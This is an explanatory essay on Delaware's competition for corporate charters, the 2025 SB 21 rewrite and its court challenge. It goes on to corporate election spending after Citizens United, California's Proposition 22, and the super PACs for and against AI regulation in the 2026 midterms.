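According to Delaware's *Financial Summary* of the governor's recommended budget for fiscal year 2027, franchise taxes and related fees on companies and partnerships supply 29.2 percent of the General Fund, second only to personal income tax at 35.8 percent. Politicians often say the share is more than a third. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* lists revenue of $2.05 billion for fiscal 2025, or about $2,000 for each of the state's roughly one million residents. Delaware's leaders credit this money for the state's lack of a sales tax.

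No single company provides much of Delaware's incorporation revenue. According to WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer touts incorporation growth, but hasn't released tax revenue data*, the largest corporations pay at most $250,000 a year in franchise tax. If Meta left, the state would lose about 0.01 percent of its incorporation revenue. A threat from Meta is still frightening because other companies might follow, and because Wilmington's law firms depend on the same business. Meanwhile, most of the people harmed by a bad rule are shareholders who live in other states and can't vote in Delaware.

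### How New Jersey lost its lead

New Jersey is an example to Delaware's politicians of how quickly a state can lose its income from incorporations. It changed its corporate law to let one corporation own shares in another, which Mitchell attributes to business lobbying and an empty treasury. Most states had forbidden this, so the big industrial combinations had relied on trusts, in which a few trustees held the shares of many companies, and courts had begun to break the trusts up. Standard Oil made its New Jersey company the parent of the whole business in 1899, and US Steel incorporated there in 1901. The incorporation fees let New Jersey pay off its debt.

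Delaware copied most of New Jersey's statute in 1899 and charged less. In 1913 Woodrow Wilson, then governor of New Jersey and president-elect, signed the Seven Sisters, antitrust laws that banned most new holding companies. Companies began to incorporate in Delaware instead. New Jersey repealed most of the laws within a few years, but the business didn't come back. Exxon Mobil, which descends from Standard Oil's New Jersey company, stayed. According to Newsmax's *Delaware Loses Over $3 Trillion as Companies Flee to Texas, Other States* (2026), it announced plans in March 2026 to move to Texas.

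### A race to the bottom, or to the top

William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, called this competition a race for the bottom in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). He argued that managers usually choose where a company incorporates, so a state that wants the fees has to please managers. He read the decisions of Delaware's courts as going along with the state's legislature. He proposed federal minimum standards for large companies, which would have left states with much less to offer, but Congress never passed them.

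Ralph Winter, a law professor and later a federal judge, replied in 1977 that Cary hadn't explained why investors put up with this. If Delaware law let managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would find it harder to raise capital, and their low share prices would attract buyers who could take them over and dismiss the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs should therefore pick a state whose law investors like.

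Roberta Romano, in *Law as a Product* (1985), added a reason to trust Delaware in particular. The state depends so heavily on incorporation fees that its legislators have a strong incentive to keep the law up to date and favorable to companies, whereas a large state with other income could reverse its policies. This explains why companies trust Delaware, but not whether shareholders should.

The two sides have argued mostly over share prices, which should fall when companies move to Delaware if Cary was right. Peter Dodd and Richard Leftwich (1980) studied 140 companies that reincorporated between 1927 and 1977. The companies' shareholders had earned unusually good returns in the two years before the move and didn't lose when it happened. Romano also found gains. But companies often move as part of a larger plan, such as a series of acquisitions, and the price may be responding to the plan.

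Robert Daines (2001) avoided that problem by comparing companies already incorporated in different states. Between 1981 and 1996, investors valued Delaware companies about 5 percent more highly, relative to their assets, than similar companies elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian (2004) then showed that only small Delaware companies had this premium from 1991 to 1996, and that it disappeared after that. These findings don't look like a race to the bottom, but the evidence that Delaware law makes companies more valuable is also weak.

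Lucian Bebchuk (1992) argued that competition between states should work well for rules where managers and shareholders want the same thing, such as a quick procedure for a merger, but badly for rules that shift money or power from shareholders to managers. Managers are the ones who propose moving to another state, and each such rule usually has too small an effect to change what investors will pay for shares. Winter's argument also relies on takeovers to punish bad managers, but managers can lobby for laws that make takeovers harder.

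### Laws against takeovers

In a hostile takeover, a bidder bypasses the board and offers to buy shares directly from shareholders, usually well above the market price. Shareholders gain from the premium, but managers often lose their jobs. From the late 1960s, states passed laws to slow such bids. The Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law in *MITE*, partly because it reached companies with little connection to the state. States then rewrote their laws as corporate law. Indiana's new law applied only to companies incorporated there and took away a large buyer's votes unless the other shareholders voted to restore them. The Court upheld it in *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987), relying heavily on a state's authority over the internal affairs of its own corporations. The doctrine that lets a company choose its law by choosing where to incorporate therefore also protected laws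 that kept its managers in place.

Romano's *The Political Economy of Takeover Statutes* (1987) examined who had asked for state laws restricting takeovers. The main sponsor of Connecticut's law was Aetna, a large insurer based in the state, and the bill passed easily. Romano found no broad coalition of unions and local communities behind it, although politicians defended such laws as protection for local jobs.

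In June 1987 the Dart Group was buying shares in Dayton Hudson, the Minneapolis retailer that later became Target. Dayton Hudson asked Minnesota's governor for help, and he called a special session at which the legislature passed a law restricting takeovers in one day. The beneficiary, its request and the resulting law are all on the record, which is rare.

The laws seem to have cost shareholders money. Jonathan Karpoff and Paul Malatesta (1989) found that the share prices of affected companies fell by about 0.3 percent on average when the press first reported a bill. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003) found that after states passed laws that delayed mergers with hostile bidders, the protected companies raised wages, opened and closed fewer plants, and became less productive and less profitable. They concluded that managers may prefer a quiet life. Workers gained from the higher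 wages, so a defender could say that the laws served part of the public.

Delaware doesn't fit a simple race to the bottom. It passed its main takeover law only in 1988, after many other states, and the law was milder than theirs because a bidder who acquires 85 percent of the shares in a single offer can merge with the company at once. Some of the strictest laws came from states protecting a local employer, which could lobby as a constituent and didn't need to threaten to reincorporate. Still, Bebchuk and Alma Cohen (2003) found that states with more antitakeover laws kept more of their local companies, so managers do seem to prefer such laws.

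### The Tesla ruling

The largest recent test began in January 2024, when Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears corporate cases without juries, cancelled a Tesla pay package worth about $56 billion to Elon Musk. Musk owned only about 21 percent of Tesla, but she found that he had controlled the negotiations with a board full of people close to him, and that shareholders had not been properly told this before they approved the package. Musk advised other founders never to incorporate in Delaware, and Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas.

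Two other rulings upset company lawyers. Three weeks after the Tesla decision, another Chancery judge struck down much of an agreement that gave the founder of the investment bank Moelis a veto over his board's decisions. The legislature overrode that ruling within months, although more than fifty law professors urged it to wait for an appeal. In April 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court tightened the law in a case about the dating company Match Group, holding that controlling shareholders needed approval from both independent directors and the other shareholders to escape close review of any deal that favoured them. Many lawyers had thought that one approval was enough for deals other than buyouts.

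On January 31, 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta was considering a move, and Dropbox announced that it was leaving. According to records obtained by CNBC (2025), Governor Matt Meyer, who had been in office less than two weeks, met online on February 1 with legislators and lawyers from firms that had represented Meta, Musk and Tesla in shareholder disputes. The next day he invited Meta's corporate secretary and its head of state policy to a second meeting. Meta was then facing shareholder investigations that could have led to billions of dollars in claims against Mark Zuckerberg and its board. *MAGA offers corporations cover to flee Delaware* reports that Walmart also threatened to leave, according to people who spoke to Semafor. A small group of corporate lawyers relayed that threat to legislators, and it remains unclear how serious it was.

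Legislators introduced Senate Bill 21 on February 17. Changes to Delaware's corporate law normally come from a council of the state bar association, but Spotlight Delaware reported that this bill drew heavily on a paper by the law professor Lawrence Hamermesh, the former vice chancellor Jack Jacobs and Leo Strine, the former chief justice who wrote with Macey that *Citizens United* misread corporate law. Strine and Hamermesh advised on the bill. Strine now works for a firm that represents Zuckerberg in another matter. John Mark Zeberkiewicz of Richards, Layton & Finger, which represented Tesla in Delaware, wrote the final draft. The firm denied that any client had influenced the work, and Senator Bryan Townsend, who sponsored the bill, denied that it had anything to do with Musk.

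### What the bill changed

Suppose a shareholder who owns 60 percent of a company sells it a warehouse worth $70 million for $100 million. He gains $30 million on the sale and loses $18 million through his shares, so he comes out $12 million ahead at the other shareholders' expense.

Under the old law, a court would generally make the controller prove that the deal was entirely fair, in both price and process, unless independent directors had negotiated it and the other shareholders had then approved it. Under the new section 144 of Delaware's corporate code, either approval is enough to stop a court from blocking the deal or awarding damages. A committee of directors must include at least two with no stake in the deal, and a majority of those disinterested members must approve it in good faith and with full information. A controller who wants to buy out the other shareholders and take the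 company private still needs both approvals.

The section also narrows who counts as a controller. A controlling shareholder must have a majority of the votes, or at least a third of them plus the power to run the company. Musk's stake in Tesla was too small to qualify. The old law set no minimum, so a judge could find that someone with 21 percent controlled a particular deal.

Shareholders could still sue if the directors had approved the warehouse deal in bad faith or without proper information, but they would need evidence. Section 220 governs which company records they can see before they sue. Judges had increasingly ordered companies to hand over emails and text messages, but the amended section mostly limits shareholders to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, usually from the past three years. Ann Lipton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Tax that the two changes would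 reinforce each other (*Musk-Linked Corporate Law Rewrite Would Stymie Investor Scrutiny*). The first leaves much of the judgment about conflicts of interest to boards that may have conflicts of their own, and the second makes it harder for shareholders to get records that might reveal those conflicts.

### The arguments over the bill

The bill's sponsors argued in a press release (Delaware Senate Democrats, 2025) that it restored Delaware's traditional balance and that shareholders would be worse off if uncertainty drove companies to "less balanced jurisdictions". They had a point about shareholders, since Nevada generally protects directors from damages unless they acted with fraud, intentional misconduct or knowing illegality. Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor whose writings influenced the bill, said the courts' policing of controlling shareholders had become overregulation. Representative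 Krista Griffith reminded her colleagues how much the state would lose if companies left.

Opponents included shareholders' lawyers, who had fees at stake. The Court of Chancery had awarded $345 million in fees in the Tesla case alone, though Tesla's appeal was still pending. Large investors with no such fees to protect also objected. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2025) warned the governor in a letter that the bill could backfire by making Delaware less attractive to the people who own its companies. Law professors Eric Talley, Sarath Sanga and Gabriel Rauterberg called the bill a direct rebuke to the judiciary.

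The Senate passed the bill without opposition, the House passed it by 32 votes to 7 on March 25, and Meyer signed it that night. The law applied to past deals as well as future ones unless a shareholder had sued or demanded records by February 17. Hals reported in *Delaware lawmakers approve corporate bill that critics call giveaway to billionaires* that the House rejected an amendment to remove the retroactive date. One lawmaker said the date would wipe out claims that shareholders were investigating against Meta's board.

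### Rutledge v. Clearway

Six weeks after the signing, Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder of Clearway Energy, sued over a deal much like the warehouse sale. He alleged that Clearway had paid its majority shareholder too much for an asset linked to a wind project in Idaho. He also asked the court to declare parts of SB 21 unconstitutional. He argued that the bill took away some of the Court of Chancery's traditional jurisdiction over breaches of trust, which Delaware's constitution protects, and that it destroyed a claim he already had when the legislature acted.

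The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026. Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors* that, on jurisdiction, the justices reasoned that Rutledge's claim would stay in Chancery and only the standard for judging it had changed. On the second argument, the justices doubted that Rutledge had lost any property, since he could still sue and had no right to expect the law to stay as it was. Talley told Bloomberg Government, for *Delaware High Court Seals Musk-Induced Corporate Law Power Shift* (2026), that the opinion gave little guidance on what would happen if the legislature kept reducing Chancery's powers. This matters because Chancery's jurisdiction would mean little if the court could hear every claim but grant no remedy.

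### Capture, competition or correction

The case that SB 21 corrected an error is stronger than the bill's opponents allow. Its drafters had published their main ideas before anyone talked of an exodus, and the rule requiring both approvals for ordinary deals was less than a year old when they revised it. But the Delaware Supreme Court had made that rule, so calling it an error means claiming that the legislature knew better than the court. The courts were also still considering the Tesla case when the bill passed. In December 2025 the Supreme Court restored Musk's pay without relying on SB 21. Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal (2026) note in *The Delaware Paradigm, Part Two* that the court decided the case on the remedy and did not change the law on who counts as a controller.

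Competition between states explains the timing of the bill. But if states were competing in the way Winter describes, investors would have welcomed the bill, and the largest organised group of them opposed it. Winter's defenders can reply that share prices are a better guide than letters from pension funds. As Bebchuk's account predicts, the bill mostly benefited founders and controlling shareholders, who were the people who could credibly threaten to leave.

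The bill meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Its text clearly shifts the law in favor of controlling shareholders, and the records of the meetings are more evidence of action than exists in most alleged cases, though they don't show that Meta asked for any particular clause. As with other legislation, the public interest is harder to define. A Delaware legislator who protects $2 billion of revenue for schools and hospitals is serving Delaware's public, even if shareholders in Ohio pay for it. So the bill as a whole looks to me like Cary's race, in which the legislature served its own voters at other people's expense.

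The retroactive date is harder to defend on those grounds. A company that reincorporates keeps its old liabilities, so shareholders could still have sued over decisions its directors made under Delaware law. Moving to Texas or Nevada wouldn't have relieved Meta's board of past claims, so Delaware didn't need to offer that relief to compete. A rule for future deals alone would have given companies the certainty they said they wanted. This clause comes closest to capture of anything in SB 21, although a legislator might have supported it just to avoid years of litigation under two sets of rules.

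It isn't clear how large the exodus would have been without the bill. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) counted a net loss for Delaware of 11 large public companies from the start of 2024 to mid-2025, after a net gain of four in the previous two years. Mondaq's *Reincorporation Considerations* found that about 30 public companies had left since January 2024, but only two were in the S&P 500, and about 18 other companies moved to Delaware. The law professor Andrew Verstein points out in *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) that private companies supply about two-thirds of Delaware's incorporation revenue, and that new incorporations there rose sharply in 2025.

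State officials credit SB 21 with reassuring companies, while opponents say few were leaving anyway. The figures are consistent with both accounts, because nobody can know what Meta or Walmart would have done if the bill had failed. New companies bring in little money at first, and the state's forecasters expect no growth in incorporation revenue in fiscal 2027 or 2028.

Competition between states has grown. In May 2025 Texas let its listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of the shares before suing on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, that could be a $30 billion stake. Collins Seitz, the Delaware chief justice who joined the *Rutledge* opinion, was due to give a talk three days later with a subtitle about avoiding a race to the bottom.

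## Corporate money in elections after Citizens United

Delaware's legislators rewrote the state's corporate law because they feared that companies would leave. Companies can also try to influence who gets elected to the legislature by paying for advertising that they don't coordinate with any campaign.

### From a ban on gifts to a right to spend

The ban on corporate gifts to federal candidates dates from the Tillman Act of 1907. In 1947 Congress also banned independent expenditures by corporations and unions, overriding President Truman's veto.

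*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) established the distinction between contributions and independent expenditures that courts still use. Congress had capped both, whoever made them. The Supreme Court upheld the caps on contributions because a donor might give a large sum in exchange for a favor. It struck down the caps on independent expenditures, reasoning that an advertisement the candidate had no part in planning is worth less to the candidate and less likely to be part of a bargain. The Court did not rule on the separate corporate ban of 1947, and Congress re-enacted it four months later.

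In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred companies from spending on a ballot question unless it materially affected their business. Under the law, questions about personal income tax never met that test. State legislators wanted a graduated income tax, which voters kept rejecting after companies campaigned against it. The Court held that speech does not lose its protection merely because the speaker is a corporation. In a footnote, it left open whether companies had the same right in elections for office.

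In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), the Court let Michigan stop the Chamber from using its general funds to pay for a newspaper advertisement supporting a candidate. The Court reasoned that advantages granted by the state, such as limited liability and perpetual life, help corporations build up wealth that has little to do with public support for their ideas. It relied on this reasoning, known as the antidistortion argument, again in 2003 to uphold a federal ban on corporate-funded broadcasts that named a candidate and aired within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election.

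Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation that took a small part of its money from businesses, challenged that ban. In January 2008 it released a 90-minute film attacking Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate, and wanted to pay to show it on cable television. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), five Supreme Court justices overruled *Austin* and struck down both the broadcast ban and the wider ban on corporate independent expenditures.

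Two months later a federal appeals court in Washington decided *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. SpeechNow wanted to collect large gifts from individuals and spend them only on independent advertising. The court struck down the $5,000 annual cap on gifts to such groups, reasoning that if independent spending can't corrupt a candidate, gifts that fund only independent spending can't either. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) soon applied the same reasoning to gifts from corporations and unions. The result was the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it makes only independent expenditures.

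*SpeechNow* probably mattered more to very rich people than *Citizens United*. *Buckley* had already let individuals buy unlimited advertising on their own, but until *SpeechNow* they could not pool unlimited sums in a committee run by professionals.

### What is still forbidden

Federal law still bars corporations from giving their own money to candidates or national parties. A company's PAC can give them limited amounts from voluntary donations, which come mostly from managers and shareholders. A super PAC may not coordinate its spending with a campaign. Foreign nationals may not spend on American elections, and federal contractors may not contribute to them. States set rules for their own elections, and some let corporations give directly to candidates.

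On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC* that capping what a political party spends in coordination with its own candidates violates the First Amendment. The caps for 2026 had been $65,300 in most House races and up to about $4 million in the largest Senate races. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Limits on Political Party Coordinated Expenditures* (2026) explains that Justice Kavanaugh accepted only one reason for limiting campaign money, which was to prevent donors from trading it for official favors. He thought that contribution limits, disclosure, and rules against using a party to pass a gift to a particular candidate already did this. Justice Kagan, dissenting, argued that the ruling reopened opportunities for the deals that contribution limits were meant to prevent.

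The ruling changes little for companies. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *NRSC v. FEC* that national parties still can't take corporate money and super PACs still can't coordinate with candidates. Wealthy individuals gain more, because national party committees can now spend without limit in coordination with their candidates. An individual may give a candidate only $3,500 per election, but may give $44,300 a year to a national party committee's general account.

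### The argument over corporate speech

Justice Kennedy's majority opinion in *Citizens United* can be reduced to four premises:

1. A limit on what a speaker may spend on political speech is a limit on the speech.
2. The government may not restrict political speech because the speaker is a corporation.
3. The only corruption that justifies a limit is the exchange of money for official favors, and independent spending doesn't cause it.
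4. Neither the wealth of corporations nor the wishes of dissenting shareholders can justify a ban instead.

Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, disputed the whole argument and denied that the law banned anyone's speech. Citizens United had a PAC with millions of dollars, which could have paid to broadcast the film at any time, and it could have used its general funds outside the 30 days before a primary. Kennedy replied that a PAC is a separate association from the company that sets it up. It needs its own treasurer, records and regular reports, and fewer than 2,000 of the country's millions of corporations had one. The two justices mostly agreed on these facts but disagreed about requiring a company to use a PAC, which can spend only what people chose to give it. Kennedy saw this as a burden on the company, while Stevens saw it as a reasonable condition.

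Kennedy supported the second premise with the example of the press. Corporations own most big newspapers and television networks, so a government that could silence corporations could silence much of the press. Congress had exempted media companies to avoid this, but Kennedy thought the exemption made matters worse, because a conglomerate that owned a television station could speak while a rival with the same interests but no station could not. Stevens answered that corporations aren't members of society, since they can't vote or run for office and people who live elsewhere may control them. He also thought Kennedy had misread *Bellotti*, which stated in a footnote that its ruling did not cover elections for office. He argued that a senator can owe a company a political debt, unlike voters who decide a referendum.

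The majority's best argument is the press example, since a ban based on corporate form alone would cover the *New York Times*. The example shows that legislators need a press exemption and that writing one is awkward, but not that they must treat an oil company and a newspaper alike.

The justices disagreed partly about the facts of corruption and partly about what the word means. Kennedy noted that the record in the 2003 case ran to more than 100,000 pages but contained no direct example of a vote exchanged for an independent expenditure. Twenty-six states already let companies spend independently, and the government had not claimed that this corrupted their politics. Stevens relied on the findings of Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who had reviewed the same record. She found that companies and unions routinely told members of Congress when they ran advertisements that helped the members.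 Members were grateful, and some suggested that donors give to groups that would run more such advertisements.

Kennedy accepted that spending might buy access or gratitude but held that neither is corruption, because politicians in a democracy are supposed to favor their supporters. Stevens thought selling access was a milder form of selling a vote, and that Congress could act against both. Under Kennedy's definition, much of what Kollar-Kotelly found couldn't count as evidence of corruption. The Court also had no new evidence on how corporate spending affects officials. Citizens United had dropped its broad challenge to the law in the trial court, and the justices revived the issue themselves, so the government never got to present any. Later courts have still had to accept as settled law that independent spending doesn't corrupt.

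Kennedy argued that every speaker, including rich individuals, pays for speech with money made in the market. He noted that 24 people gave $142 million to one kind of political group in the 2004 elections, while more than three-quarters of corporations that pay the federal corporate income tax take in less than $1 million a year. Stevens thought that corporations' resources, legal structure and focus on profit still gave legislators good reason to worry about their part in elections. Kennedy's figures show that a ban on corporate spending is a clumsy way to limit the influence of wealth, because it covers small businesses but not billionaires, but they don't show that the influence of large companies is harmless.

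### When managers spend shareholders' money

Executives who donate personally to a campaign spend their own money, but when their company buys a campaign advertisement, the shareholders pay, and some of them may support the other candidate.

Kennedy thought shareholders could deal with political spending they opposed through votes and other company procedures. He also thought the law was badly designed to protect them, since it covered only certain broadcasts close to an election and applied even to a company with a single owner. He added, in a passage quoted in *Money Managers in the Middle* (Taub 2012), that the Internet made it easy for shareholders to learn what their companies spent. Stevens doubted that shareholders had much power, because many Americans own shares through mutual funds and don't know which companies they own, and because courts seldom overrule a business decision that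 managers made in good faith.

In *Corporate Political Speech* (2010), law professors Bebchuk and Jackson accepted the ruling and asked who should decide on a company's political spending. Existing law treats this spending like an ordinary business decision, so directors and executives have almost complete authority over it. Bebchuk and Jackson proposed separate rules. According to Columbia Law School's *Shareholders Should Have Final Say on Corporate Political Spending* (2010), shareholders could veto the amount, and independent directors would oversee the decisions.

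Shareholders have little reason to fight over any one gift. If a company worth $100 billion gives $10 million to a super PAC, someone with $10,000 of its shares has paid $1. The larger danger is that managers might use the money to win favorable laws, such as one that makes them harder to dismiss.

Shareholders can't object to spending they don't know about, either. Companies can give to nonprofits that run political ads without naming their donors. In 2011, a group of law professors that Bebchuk and Jackson helped lead asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make listed companies disclose their political spending. From the end of 2015, Congress barred the agency from using its budget to finish such a rule. In Delaware, SB 21 has since made it harder for shareholders to see company emails, where managers might discuss a gift they never bring to the board.

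The law professor John Coates (2012) tested whether corporate political activity benefits shareholders, using companies in the S&P 500. In heavily regulated industries, nearly all the companies lobbied or ran a PAC, and this had no clear relationship with their value. In other industries, politically active companies tended to give shareholders weaker rights, and investors valued them less relative to their assets. Firms that had been active in 2008 were also worth less than others in 2010, after Citizens United. This fits the idea that managers spend on politics for their own benefit, but poor performance may also lead managers to turn to politics. Coates mostly had to measure lobbying and PACs, because companies disclose little of their spending on elections.

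### Did the ruling change who wins?

*Citizens United* changed the rules only in states that had restricted corporate independent expenditures, so economists can compare those states with the rest. In *Money Talks*, Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2012) identified 24 states that had banned or capped such spending and 26 that hadn't. Using data on 31,080 state legislative races from 2000 to 2010, they estimated how the chance of a Republican win changed after the ruling in each group.

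In *The Business of American Democracy*, Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016) estimate that *Citizens United* raised Republicans' chances of winning state house races by about 4 percentage points, and by 10 or more in several states. The working paper's estimate was about 2 points. The method compares the change in Republicans' chances in states that the ruling affected with the change in states that it didn't. If, for example, the average Republican's chance of winning a seat rose between 2008 and 2010 by 16 points in the affected states and by 12 points in the others, the method would attribute 12 points to the national mood and the other 4 to the ruling.

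This design controls for anything that affected all states equally, such as the unpopularity of the Democratic president in 2010, but not for a national swing that was stronger in the states that had bans. Those states included Michigan and Wisconsin, where Republicans made large gains in 2010, perhaps partly because of the recession in manufacturing. The working paper covers only one election after the ruling, so it can't show whether the gap lasted. The ruling also freed unions to spend, so the estimate is the net effect of corporate and union spending.

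The evidence on spending itself is less complete, because many states didn't require groups to report it. Spencer and Wood, in *Citizens United, States Divided*, had data for 18 states. As Klumpp and colleagues report, independent spending doubled between 2006 and 2010 in the states that lost their bans, relative to the others. In North Carolina, outside groups spent $2.6 million on the 2010 state elections, 92 percent of it for Republicans. Three groups connected with Art Pope, chairman of the discount chain Variety Wholesalers, accounted for 72 percent of the spending. The chain funded one of the groups, though it is hard to say whether the money served the company's interests or Pope's politics.

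*Independent Spending in State Supreme Court Elections After Citizens United* reports that pro-union groups became much more active in state supreme court races after 2010, while pro-business groups seem to have become less active.

### Did it change the law?

A Republican victory doesn't necessarily produce the law a company wants. *Citizens United, Independent Expenditures, and Agency Costs* (Werner and Coleman 2015) examines state antitakeover statutes, which benefit managers at shareholders' expense and are the kind of law Aetna and Dayton Hudson had sought. The study covers 38 states over 15 years before *Citizens United*. During that time, seven of the states banned corporate independent expenditures, after a scandal or under pressure from reformers.

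When companies could spend independently on elections, states had on average about one more antitakeover law out of a possible five, a large difference given that the average state had only 2.5. The estimate accounts for lobbying. Werner (2015), in *Corporate managers protect themselves at shareholders' expense with campaign spending*, also finds that the effect appeared only where more than 22 percent of lower-house seats were competitive. Legislators seem to have worried about what companies could spend only when their own seats were at risk.

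This is the most direct evidence that spending rights produce laws that managers want. Its main weakness is that states didn't adopt their bans at random. Voters' anger about corporate influence may lead a state both to ban corporate spending and to lose interest in protecting managers, in which case the ban wouldn't explain why the state has no antitakeover law. Only seven states changed their rules, so a few unusual ones could affect the result. Werner and Coleman also compare states by what the law allowed, so they can't tell whether companies spent much or legislators only feared that they would.

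Earlier work by Werner and Coleman found no effect of independent expenditures on minimum wages, inequality or how liberal a state's policies were. Werner's explanation is that business has most influence over specialised subjects that few voters follow, such as corporate law. The passage of SB 21 fits this explanation, since few people in Delaware outside the legal profession had reason to follow the bill.

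### Companies that wrote their own employment law

The companies that wanted California's Proposition 22 won even though it was a well-known measure. In 2018 the state's supreme court made it much harder for businesses to treat workers as independent contractors, who don't get a minimum wage, overtime or unemployment insurance. The legislature put the court's test into a statute, AB 5, in 2019. Uber and Lyft kept treating their drivers as contractors, the state sued them, and in August 2020 a judge ordered them to comply.

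By then, the companies had written a replacement. Proposition 22 classed app-based drivers as contractors and gave them some benefits in return. They would earn at least 120 percent of the minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a job and finishing it, so time spent waiting for a job was unpaid. They would also get 30 cents a mile for expenses and, if they worked enough hours, help with health insurance. The legislature could amend the measure only by a seven-eighths vote, and only in ways consistent with its purpose.

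Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates spent about $205 million on the campaign for Proposition 22, then a record for a California ballot measure. Opponents, mainly unions, had about a tenth as much. The measure passed in November 2020 with nearly 59 percent of the vote.

Drivers and a union sued, and a trial judge struck the measure down in 2021 because it limited the legislature's power over workers' compensation. An appeals court reversed most of that decision in 2023 but removed a clause that restricted legislation on collective bargaining by drivers. The California Supreme Court upheld the measure unanimously in 2024. In 2025 the state gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise while remaining contractors, which the removal of that clause had allowed. Uber and Lyft accepted the law in a deal that also cut the insurance they had to carry.

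Corporate spending on Proposition 22 did not depend on *Citizens United*, because *Bellotti* had protected corporate spending on ballot measures since 1978. *Bellotti* rested partly on the reasoning that a referendum has no official to corrupt. But Proposition 22 shows that companies can get the law they want without an official's help. They could draft it themselves, pay to put it on the ballot and advertise it to voters who mostly had no stake in drivers' pay. Nobody can show that the money decided the result, since many voters liked cheap rides and many drivers wanted flexible hours. But the evidence of what the companies did and intended is complete, and such evidence is hard to find in other cases.

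### Three super PACs in the 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 are a more recent test of whether an industry can buy itself better rules. Three networks of super PACs and allied groups spent heavily on technology policy. Fairshake, which cryptocurrency companies set up before the 2024 elections, wants favorable rules for their business. Leading the Future copied its methods for artificial intelligence and wants a single, light federal law in place of state regulation. Public First began as a response to Leading the Future and supports stricter rules. NDTV Profit (2026) reported what they spent and, for the two AI networks, how their candidates did:

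| Network | Goal | Spent on the midterms | Candidates who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation of AI | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | Stricter regulation of AI | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Fairshake | Favorable rules for cryptocurrency | $166 million | No count given |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still too close to call at the time. Its win rate was 85 percent, compared with 59 percent for Public First, but many of its candidates were running in safe seats. A group can get a high win rate by backing favorites, even if its money has no effect. If it backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance, it should expect about 43 winners. A better test would compare each result with a forecast made before the money arrived, but even that would be difficult because groups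 also spend where they expect a late swing.

Spending on a safe seat may still make sense. The winner of the dominant party's primary will almost certainly win the seat, and few people vote in primaries, so money has more effect there. An analysis by The Intercept, relayed by HR NEWS (2026), found that the two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina narrowly won her Democratic primary after a Public First PAC spent more than $1.6 million on her behalf. Money could have decided a race that close, though one narrow win doesn't prove that it did.

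Alex Bores, who introduced New York's RAISE Act, ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target, and its network spent about $8 million against him. On June 23 he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, by about 39 percent to 35 percent with most of the votes counted.

Leading the Future claimed a victory, but Bores's four-point loss can't be credited to one group. Public First's network had spent $13 million to $15 million for Bores, depending on the count, so more AI money was spent for him than against him. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his campaign. Bores thought the attacks on him had mainly drawn attention to AI, and some observers told The Intercept that they had helped him by letting him run against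 the industry.

The industry suffered its most expensive loss in November, in South Carolina, which Donald Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* adds that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent more than $500,000 on House candidates in Montana and North Carolina who also lost. Several Republicans backed by Public First lost too, but Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, won House seats with its help.

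The election results do not establish that voters punished candidates for taking the AI industry's money. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do more harm than good, and several Democrats campaigned successfully against data centres. But Democrats did well across the country for many reasons, and most Republicans who lost had no AI money. HR NEWS notes that polls before the election suggested few voters ranked AI among the issues that would decide their vote.

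### Company money and personal money

Much of the "industry" money in these races came from individuals rather than companies. Scripps News (2026) lists Leading the Future's main donors as Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected, although it was his own money. Scripps also reported that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, its network's nonprofit arm. The Intercept reported that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from spending its gift on elections, though a restricted gift still frees a group's other money for that use. Fairshake is closest to typical corporate spending, since its largest donors have been the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple, along with Andreessen and Horowitz's venture capital firm.

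Corporate spending on elections has grown fast. Public Citizen, whose analysis HR NEWS summarises, counted about $737 million in the 2026 midterms, 60 percent more than in 2024 and 40 percent of corporate spending on federal elections since *Citizens United*. If these figures are right, companies spent only about $600 million in all seven federal elections from 2010 to 2022. Most big companies seem to have made little use of their new right to spend, probably because they have customers in both parties. The surge came mainly from a few industries with a lot at stake in new rules. Crypto, online betting and big technology companies gave more than half of the 2026 total. The true figures are probably higher, because some nonprofits don't name their donors.

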